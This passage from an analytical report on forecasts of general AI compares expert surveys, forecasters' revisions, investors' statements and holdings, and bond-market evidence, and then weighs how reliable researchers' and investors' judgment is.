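The surveys contain a much larger inconsistency. AI Impacts asks some participants when HLMI will arrive and others when all occupations will become fully automatable. In the latest edition, the second group's date was 2098, 56 years later than the first group's. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts asks when machines could do the jobs, not when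 employers will use them. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Participants may picture individual tasks in one case and whole professions, such as surgery or teaching, in the other.

The wording of the question thus changes the predicted date more than eight years of AI progress changed it. This is a good reason to distrust any single date, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend, since each group kept getting the same question. The predicted date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

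For the latest sample, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and only about 10% responded. It analysed 1,580 answers after removing people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were about 21 months old when published. They predate both GPT-5 and Astra's results on unfamiliar games, so the 2042 forecast is a poor guide to what researchers think in December 2026.

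The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has more recent answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly in waves. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the organisers turned experts' most common written answers about AI's cognitive limitations into forecasting questions for the next wave. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports on a wave from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

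Assuming that AGI will arrive by 2100 makes the estimated date earlier. If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 in that case, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the 50% date without the assumption is later than 2050. The survey defines AGI as a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

HLMI covers physical work as well, so by definition alone it should come later than the panel's AGI. But the AI Impacts respondents, who answered more than a year before the panel, expected HLMI by 2042, sooner than the panel expected AGI. The difference must therefore come from who answered, how the questions were asked, or the panel's condition that most of its members agree.

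Both groups are more cautious than the heads of the leading companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the average expert with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said at Davos that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends give central estimates in between, in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

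### Changes of mind in late 2026

Several forecasters have publicly revised their views since the panel answered. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, did so twice in a year. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that in late December the group moved its forecast for autonomous programming to the 2030s and its forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2034. Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references a November 2026 update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which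 AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further.

The group has revised its forecast in both directions, which is a good sign and makes its members seem less likely to look only for reasons for alarm. The revisions also show how uncertain these forecasts are, since the group moved the date back by several years and then forward again in response to less than a year of new results.

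Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI rather than building it, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026, he wrote in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that his forecasts for the end of the year had been too low, and that most AI experts had also expected slower progress. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, similarly estimated a year to 18 months in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, but said that AI still falls short in aspects of common sense.

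It is hard to know how typical these people are, because a dramatic change of mind gets more attention than an unchanged opinion. The nearest thing to a count is a poll of 103 AI researchers that the technology publication Cybernews ran in early October, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of those polled, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside the system's training. That is an easier standard than HLMI, and the sample is small, so the results do not show that researchers in general have moved their forecasts from 2042 to about 2030.

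About 52% of the same researchers said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, a view similar to the doubts about scaling in the 2025 AAAI survey. Since 66% thought AGI was here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both views. For them, an early date depends on somebody finding a new idea soon. They could accept much of the method reading while rejecting the claim that AI is still far from its goal.

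## What have technology investors said, and what do market prices imply?

Experienced technology investors disagree about AI at least as much as researchers do. Bond prices, which combine the bets of far more people, suggested in the early 2020s that investors as a group did not expect AI to transform or destroy the economy within ten years, but they are weak evidence about longer periods. The table lists seven well-known statements by investors or founders who became investors.

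| Speaker and date | Claim and main reason | Financial position | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch Kapor, 2002 | No machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, because most human knowledge comes from experience and nobody writes it down | A $20,000 bet, payable to a non-profit | Undecided, but forecasters expect him to lose |
| Paul Allen, 2011 | No human-level AI by 2045, because the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more | Paid for a brain-research institute, and later an AI institute | Too early to judge, but AI has advanced without that understanding |
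| Peter Thiel, 2014 and 2021 | Replacement by computers is a worry for the 22nd century; by 2021, Silicon Valley had largely stopped talking about AGI | Early backer of DeepMind, donor to AI-risk research | Too early to judge the first claim; the second was soon out of date |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | General AI is advancing very fast and could cause serious danger within ten years | Former investor in DeepMind, part-owner of another AI start-up | No such disaster by 2024, but progress did speed up |
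| Sequoia Capital, January 2026 | AGI is here, because AI agents can figure things out | Stakes in many AI companies | True on its own loose definition, disputed on stricter ones |
| Marc Andreessen, January 2026 | AI is the biggest technological revolution of his life, and customers are already paying for it | Runs a firm with large AI holdings | Sales kept growing, but AI shares fell sharply in November |
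| Michael Burry, February and September 2026 | Language models cannot reach understanding, because they start from language instead of reason | Bets against Nvidia and Palantir | AI shares fell, but the technical claim looks weak |

### Kapor's bet and Allen's complexity brake

Kapor founded the software company Lotus and later became an investor. He bet against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and both men's arguments appear in *By 2029 no computer ... will have passed the Turing Test* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kapor accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance test or win at Jeopardy, since those depend on remembered facts. But he thought a smart judge could expose any machine by asking about sensations, feelings and everyday life. He argued that people learn about these by living, so a machine that had read a whole library would still not know them.

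Kurzweil expected ordinary chips to match the brain's computing power before 2020. He thought researchers would then copy the brain's methods, perhaps by sending scanners the size of blood cells through its capillaries. Once a machine had mastered basic language, he expected it to read all human literature and millions of websites.

Language models learned to converse mainly by reading, which Kapor had said would fail, and their developers did not need the brain scans that Kurzweil was counting on. Kurzweil may win the bet even though his reasoning was partly wrong.

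The bet was still open in April 2026. Its rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours, so the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed as human don't settle it. Kurzweil didn't claim victory in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test. He found it lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's 2020 question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test in time. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a small play-money market on Manifold, put his chance of winning at 60% in July 2025.

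Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, wrote his essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves for MIT Technology Review. They were answering Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 there would be a singularity, a point after which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee the results. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

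Kurzweil assumed that knowledge of the brain would grow exponentially, as computing power had. Allen and Greaves doubted that scientists would understand the brain soon, because of a "complexity brake". They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further step takes more work. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their conclusion that the singularity would be "a very long time coming".

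This argument may well be right about neuroscience, but it is less convincing about AI, because developers have since made great progress on building AI from scratch. They train a network on examples and don't need a theory of how it solves each problem, so slow progress on theory need not hold them back much. This removes much of the support for the 2045 forecast, though it doesn't refute it.

### Thiel and Musk

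Thiel and Musk are the most useful pair in the table because they had so much in common. Both made a fortune from PayPal, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and spoke about general AI that year.

In his book *Zero to One*, Thiel wrote that computers replacing people was a worry for the 22nd century. Until then, he expected computers to complement people, since the two are good at different things. In a comment on the website Edge that was soon deleted, Musk wrote that AI, by which he did not mean narrow AI, was advancing incredibly fast. He expected a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. He said people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving.

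Thiel also had some exposure to DeepMind, yet whatever he and Musk learned as investors, their forecasts differed by most of a century. Musk was closer on the pace of progress. He was wrong if he meant that a disaster would probably happen by 2024, but not necessarily wrong if he meant only that there was some risk of one.

In 2021 Thiel said that people in Silicon Valley no longer talked much about AGI, and that he worried more about governments using AI for surveillance. His claim about AGI described what people were discussing, not technical progress, and it was a poor description even then. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and several of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. ChatGPT made AGI a common subject again in 2022.

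Musk said in May 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks, offered to bet $100,000 against him. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, matched the offer within hours and that other experts raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not respond. One test in the wager was whether AI could turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. After the Lean proofs of 2026, that looks much closer than it did in 2022, when it seemed remote.

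### The statements of 2026

In Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay from that January, the venture capitalists Pat Grady and Sonya Huang announced that AGI "is here, now". They defined it as "the ability to figure things out", and admitted that as investors they had no authority to offer a technical definition. They wrote that figuring things out takes knowledge, reasoning, and the ability to keep trying until something works. In their view, training on text gave models knowledge, OpenAI's o1 added reasoning in 2024, and coding agents had acquired the third ability in the few weeks before the essay.

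Grady and Huang's main example is a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles and finds them uninformative, so it looks for popular conference talks. It then checks which speakers have a real following online and which may be ready to leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email. Grady and Huang do not say whether this happened or whether the candidate took the job, and they offer no comparison with a human recruiter. The example illustrates what they mean by AGI but is hardly evidence that AGI exists.

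They also concede that agents hallucinate, lose track of context and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction. They estimate that an agent could work reliably for only about 30 minutes. If that time doubled every seven months, as they assumed, agents would reach a full day of work in 2028 and a century of work in 2037. If it doubled every five months, roughly the rate METR measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5, they would reach a full day of work around September 2027. The 2037 date deserves far less confidence than the earlier ones because it depends on eleven years of uninterrupted exponential growth.

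In January, Andreessen, who co-founded the web-browser company Netscape and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called AI the biggest technological revolution of his lifetime, bigger than the Internet. He pointed to how quickly AI companies' revenue was growing. He could be right even if no AI system were general, because many excellent narrow programs might together transform the economy, as electricity did.

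Burry, who made his name by betting against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, argued in *History Rhymes* (Burry, 2026) that thought comes before words, and that developers of language models, by putting language first, are building "an increasingly sophisticated mirror". The essay retells an 1880 newspaper story about Melville Ballard, a deaf teacher. As a child, before he had learned any formal language, Ballard saw a tree stump and asked himself whether the first man had grown out of it. According to Financial Express (2026), Burry promoted the essay again on 30 September, two days after saying that the AI bubble might burst sooner than he had expected.

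Ballard's story is good evidence that a person can reason without formal language, but Burry's argument requires that a system trained on language first cannot learn to reason afterwards, which the story does not show. Burry also proposed "Ballard's Test", by which nothing has a capacity for understanding until it demonstrates reason without language. AlphaZero arguably passes, because it plans ahead in chess without words, although it can only play board games. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it had to discover, comes closer to what Burry seems to want, though he could object that it takes written notes as it plays.

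Burry's financial forecast was more accurate. In late November, NDTV Profit's *The Man Who Called the 2008 Crash Has Turned Bullish* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen about 39% from their October peak, and that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen about 76% from their high. Burry wrote that he had "tried to warn you all".

But IBTimes UK's *I Tried to Warn You All* attributes the fall to worries about Nvidia's accounting and profit margins, and about companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. These worries have little to do with whether language models can reason. CoreWeave made $207 million in operating income in the third quarter and paid $846 million in net interest. Nvidia's quarterly revenue meanwhile doubled to $115.8 billion. Burry may have been right about the price of AI companies but wrong about what AI can do.

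### Do the statements follow the holdings?

All three statements from 2026 favor the speakers' own investments. Sequoia had backed most of the start-ups that Grady and Huang named as examples of AI workers already available for hire, and it was looking for more AI companies to back. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* reports that the firm passed on the chip company Etched in 2023, when its founders were students, and later mounted "an all-out charm offensive" for a chance to invest. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and many smaller AI companies.

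Burry stood to gain from the opposite view. *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* (Ren, 2025) reports that, according to regulatory filings, his fund bought put options on Nvidia and Palantir in the third quarter of 2025. A put option gains value when a share price falls. In May 2026 he disclosed that put options on the two companies made up as much as 80% of his portfolio. He also sells a newsletter with more than 342,000 subscribers, and most of the essay on Ballard is behind its paywall.

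The four earlier speakers fit this pattern much less well. Kapor had only the bet at stake. Thiel had put money into DeepMind, so talk of imminent AGI would have helped him more than talk of the 22nd century. He also gave more than a million dollars to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger from smarter-than-human machines, but research on a danger can be worth funding even if the danger is remote. Allen's opinion that the brain is extremely hard to understand did suit the founder of a brain-research institute. But he evidently did not think slow progress was a reason to stop funding AI research. He later founded an AI institute, in 2014, and in 2018 he gave it $125 million, partly for work on common sense, the problem that Minsky had accused the field of neglecting.

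A warning about AI can help to sell it, so one can't assume that a pessimistic investor has nothing to gain. Musk's 2014 warning about a technology he had invested in looks like a statement against his own interest, but Burry would probably disagree. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, with Musk's support, Burry called the idea self-serving. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he thinks companies that describe their product as dangerously powerful are advertising it, and that a slowdown would protect them from cheaper competitors. Tom's Guide notes that this is an allegation, and that Anthropic had been warning of catastrophic risks for years.

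A match between an investor's stated opinion and holdings is also weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly thinks AI shares are too expensive has good reason to bet against them. A better test is whether the opinion changes when the holdings do. In November Burry sold the last of his options against the Nasdaq 100 and called himself "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning that nearly all his investments would gain from rising prices. He did not announce a higher opinion of language models, and he still planned to bet against Nvidia once its price recovered. This suggests that his opinion of the technology doesn't just follow his current trades.

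Seven hand-picked statements can't establish how investors in general behave. These investors had long experience and early access to AI companies, but they reached different conclusions. They were also answering different questions. Kapor, Allen and Thiel argued versions of the distance reading, Burry criticised a method, and Sequoia claimed that a new capability existed. None of the doubters claimed that AI had made no progress at all since the 1970s.

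### What interest rates should show

Prices have an advantage over statements, because an investor who is wrong loses money. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the best price to look at is the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. A standard equation in economics is

$$r=\rho+\gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the expected growth rate of consumption. The number $\rho$ measures how much people prefer having something now to having it later, and it includes the chance that they won't be alive later. The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly they want to avoid being poor in some years and rich in others.

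If $\rho$ is 1%, $\gamma$ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, it is 11%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and some will want to borrow so they can spend sooner, which lets lenders charge higher rates. Chow and colleagues use the example of 30% growth, which some forecasters think advanced AI could bring, and get a rate of 31%.

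Expected catastrophe also raises the real interest rate, because people have less reason to save for years they may not live to see. If investors think there is a 5% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, $\rho$ rises from 1% to about 6%, and the real rate goes from 3% to 8%. Chow and colleagues support this with studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

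Actual rates were low. The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong, in which case investors could make large profits by betting on higher rates.

How much this evidence rules out depends on the probability involved, because hardly anyone is certain about AI. A bond is nearly worthless to its owner if abundance or extinction arrives before it matures. If the chance of that is $q$ and the bond matures in $T$ years, its price falls by a fraction $q$, and its yearly return rises by about

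$$\frac{-\ln(1-q)}{T}$$

| Chance of abundance or extinction before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would therefore push a 10-year real rate of 3% up to about 10%, and Chow and colleagues found no rate above 5% in their data. They are right that investors rejected the shortest forecasts. But a 10% chance within thirty years would add only 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of an ageing population or a change in government borrowing. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect transformative AI within ten years, but only weak evidence that they thought it very unlikely in their lifetimes.

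*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that a one-year real interest rate of 1.2% is "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next twenty years. A one-year rate depends on what people expect over that year, so it has almost no bearing on the next twenty. The 30-year rate of 1.6%, which the paper also cites, is more relevant.

### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how rates changed when a company released an important new model. They measured rates using bond yields. A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises.

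Their 2025 version covered 15 model release dates in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. Under the interest-rate argument, yields should have risen if the new models made explosive growth or catastrophe seem closer. An MIT Sloan article says that bond prices fell, but it was yields that fell. In an October 2025 opinion piece, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that bond investors seemed "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth".

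The July 2026 update doubles the number of release dates to 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities around these dates. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured how much yields moved around those. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence.

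They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This makes it more likely that the market was reacting to news about AI rather than something else that happened in the same weeks.

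In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of abundance or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that, if changing beliefs about abundance or extinction explain the whole fall in yields, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an event by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total is about 2.9 points. To fall that far, investors' estimate must have started at 2.9% a year or higher, which is at least about 59% over thirty years. Bond traders are very unlikely to have believed that in November 2022. Adding up the releases may be a mistake, since opinions can move back between them, but the simple model probably leaves out something important.

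*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Most of the models in the original study were closed, meaning that the company did not release the weights. Björkegren added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases, as before, but rose by about as much around the open ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero.

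It is unclear why a closed model would lower investors' growth expectations and a similar open model would raise them. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely, or lead more companies to borrow and build their own systems. The timing could also be a coincidence. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between cases where forecasters moved their AGI date earlier and cases where they moved it later. This conflicts with the 2026 update, but the two studies used different sets of models.

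Other economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even when investors expect AI to speed up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own shares. Workers who expect to lose their jobs save more and want safe bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers their yields. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), the prospect of transformative AI pushes interest rates up because households compete to build up wealth before it arrives. If both results can follow from reasonable assumptions, a change in yields alone can't show which way expectations about AI have moved.

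Andrews and Farboodi now say that their data can't show which explanation is correct, a more cautious position than they took in their 2025 opinion piece. Their results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but don't establish what those investors expect from it.

### Objections to reading forecasts from prices

Even the basic equation works poorly in practice. With 2% growth it predicts a real rate of 3%, but the 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. This 2.3-point error is as large as the effect of a 50% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues blame bad estimates of expected inflation, and they find a clear positive relationship using inflation-linked bonds. But their data cover four countries for about 23 to 37 years. That allows roughly ten separate ten-year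 periods, many of which overlap in time with periods from other countries. None of them included growth near 10%.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly brings cures and inventions that nobody can buy today, people may not feel able to spend the benefits early. Someone who expects a cure for cancer in 2040 may even save more to afford it.

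Prices also reflect only the beliefs that people with money act on. If a few thousand people in AI laboratories expect AGI in 2028, but the pension funds and central banks that hold most government bonds have hardly considered it, interest rates will barely move. In theory, those few thousand people can bet that rates will rise until prices adjust. A 30-year bond that pays no interest until the end loses about 26% of its value when its yield rises by one point, so betting against it could be very profitable. But the trader profits only when other investors change their minds, and has to pay to hold the bet until then. Anyone who bet against Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, as Burry's fund did, had to wait more than a year for the share price to peak. A trader who expects extinction has even less reason to bet on it, because there would be no time to spend the profit.

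Share prices are an even worse guide to AGI. A chip maker can become very valuable because businesses use AI to write software, answer customers and choose advertisements, and none of these uses requires a general system. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, describes another reason to buy technology shares: if people lose their jobs to AI, owning shares in the companies that build it would partly make up for the loss. People who buy shares for this reason raise prices whatever they think about future profits.

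Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices. In a common formula, a share whose dividend $D$ grows at rate $g$ forever is worth $D/(r-g)$, where $r$ is the interest rate. With 2% growth and a 3% interest rate, the share is worth 100 times its dividend. If growth rises to 10% and the interest rate to 11%, as in the earlier example, it is still worth 100 times its dividend, because the higher interest rate cancels the faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the broad American share market nor Nvidia's share price moved much around model releases, even those that shifted forecasts of AGI to earlier dates.

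Companies' spending may be a better sign of what their managers believe. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), as described by Andrews and Farboodi, estimates with great uncertainty that the large technology companies' spending on AI makes sense only if they expect fast economic growth. But those companies are a small part of the economy, and if each fears losing its customers to a rival with better AI, all of them could build more data centres than any of them thinks the economy needs.

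## How reliable is the judgment of investors and of researchers?

Researchers' judgment deserves more weight on what AI systems can do, and investors' on what customers will pay for. Neither group has shown that it can predict when general AI will arrive. Both include people with decades of experience, but experience improves judgment only when it comes with the right kind of feedback.

### When experience makes judgment reliable

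The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that after several years of discussion they agreed on most of what mattered.

In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Nurses in a neonatal ward could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen enough sick babies to recognise the signs. To develop this kind of skill, people need an environment regular enough for the signs to be reliable, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

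Predictions of individual share prices and of distant political events fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed which share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He remained confident even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

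Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each one by feeling the tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease. Investors may have a milder form of this problem, because money and advice from a famous firm help a start-up succeed, and its success then seems to confirm that the firm chose well.

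Judging a technical result meets both conditions fairly well. A machine-learning researcher who thinks a change will improve a model can run the experiment and often find out within days, and can repeat this hundreds of times in a career. Researchers can't quickly check a judgment about whether a method will matter in twenty years, because the answer comes decades later. Brooks and his colleagues were skilled researchers when they wrongly decided that backpropagation was a dead end.

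An investor who picks companies gets slower feedback. Private equity funds, including venture capital funds, usually have ten to twelve years to return their investors' money. *Skill and luck in private equity performance* points out that nobody knows a fund's final return until the end of its life. A partner may therefore see the complete results of only three or four funds before retiring, and the industry will have changed in the meantime.

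Predicting when AGI will arrive meets neither condition, because nobody has seen it arrive and learned which signs came first. Skill at a related task doesn't make up for that lack of experience. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are good at some parts of their job and poor at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". A financial analyst, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

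### Skill in venture capital

Some venture capital firms do better than others for a long time. Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, studied 746 funds and found that a firm whose fund had beaten the industry would probably beat it again with its next fund. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, put the correlation between the performance of successive venture funds in that study at nearly 0.7. Managers who buy listed shares show almost no such persistence.

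The 2005 study's data later turned out to be flawed. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with cash-flow records from institutions that invested in the funds, for a sample that included 1,408 venture funds. It confirmed that venture returns persist. But someone choosing a fund has to rely on the interim results of the firm's previous fund, and persistence measured that way has been weaker since 2000.

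Nanda and colleagues found little evidence that investors' persistent success comes from a talent for spotting good companies. They analysed 46,013 investments from 1961 to 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where co-author Samila works. If two of a firm's first ten companies went public rather than one, its later investments went public about 1.6 percentage points more often. This is a relative gain of about 8%, since fewer than one investment in five ends that way.

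Comparing investments from the same year, state, industry and stage of development removed about half of this advantage. Much early success therefore came from investing in the right place at the right time, and firms that did this once had no consistent ability to do it again. The rest of the advantage seems to come mainly from reputation. Founders will accept a lower price to get a famous investor, so a firm that was lucky early on can choose from better companies. Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has said that success in venture capital is probably 10% picking and 90% finding the right deals and getting founders to choose you.

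Nanda and colleagues found no lasting skill in choosing the right industry at the right time, which is the part of an investor's job that most resembles forecasting a technology. Good past returns are therefore a poor reason to believe an investor's forecast of AGI. Poor returns are also weak evidence against the forecast, since the investor may have understood the technology but paid too much for the shares.

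Investors' judgment is hard to test because they help the companies they choose. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), by Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky, avoids this problem by studying MIT's Venture Mentoring Service. Experienced business people there read short summaries of new ventures and say which ones they would like to advise. They don't meet the founders first, and the founders never learn how many people were interested. The paper compares the responses of 251 entrepreneurs, investors and executives with what later happened to 537 ventures. These experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software.

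*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015), an earlier version of the study, covered 652 ventures, of which about 22% reached regular sales. A venture's chance of doing so was 3.8 percentage points higher if interest in it was one standard deviation higher. Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Scott and colleagues suggest that combining many different opinions is what makes the predictions useful, which is a reason to prefer a large group's average to one eminent person's view.

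AI companies don't fit neatly into either category. Those that build models do a great deal of research, as life-sciences companies do, but most start-ups that use those models sell software, where the experts showed no skill. The ventures in the earlier version also date from 2005 to 2012, before most business people had heard of deep learning. Predicting whether one product will reach the market is also a much narrower task than predicting how far a technology can go.

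### Researchers' predictions since the 1970s

Few people have scored AI researchers' forecasts, partly because many of the forecasts have no clear test or concern dates still in the future. For several years the best-known assessment was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, most commonly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

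This finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. The published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about what the data meant. The correction removes a reason to think that experts know no more than other people, but it provides no evidence that they know more.

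AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the predictions are spread over about a century, so most of them must be wrong by a wide margin. Their average could still be informative.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which reanalyses the same data, suggests that AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do. People who predict AI in public statements also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A predictor's age made practically no difference, so there is no sign that people expect AI to arrive just in time to benefit them.

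The collection contains only six predictions from before 1980, and they were probably more optimistic than later ones. But in 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 computer scientists, and most of them apparently expected, correctly, that human-level AI would take more than forty years. The common belief that early researchers all thought success was a generation away relies heavily on public predictions by a few confident people, including Simon and Minsky.

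The same selection problem affects *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), in which Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh closely examined well-known predictions and concluded that experts were generally overconfident. They may be right about experts in general, but modest predictions rarely become famous, so a sample of famous predictions tends to leave them out.

### The milestones of 2016

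AI Impacts' 2016 survey is a better test, because it also asked researchers to predict when AI would reach specific milestones. The table lists some of these milestones, with the median predictions converted into calendar years. The outcomes are approximate, because hardly anyone has run the tests exactly as the survey described them.

| Milestone | Median expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by then |
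| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
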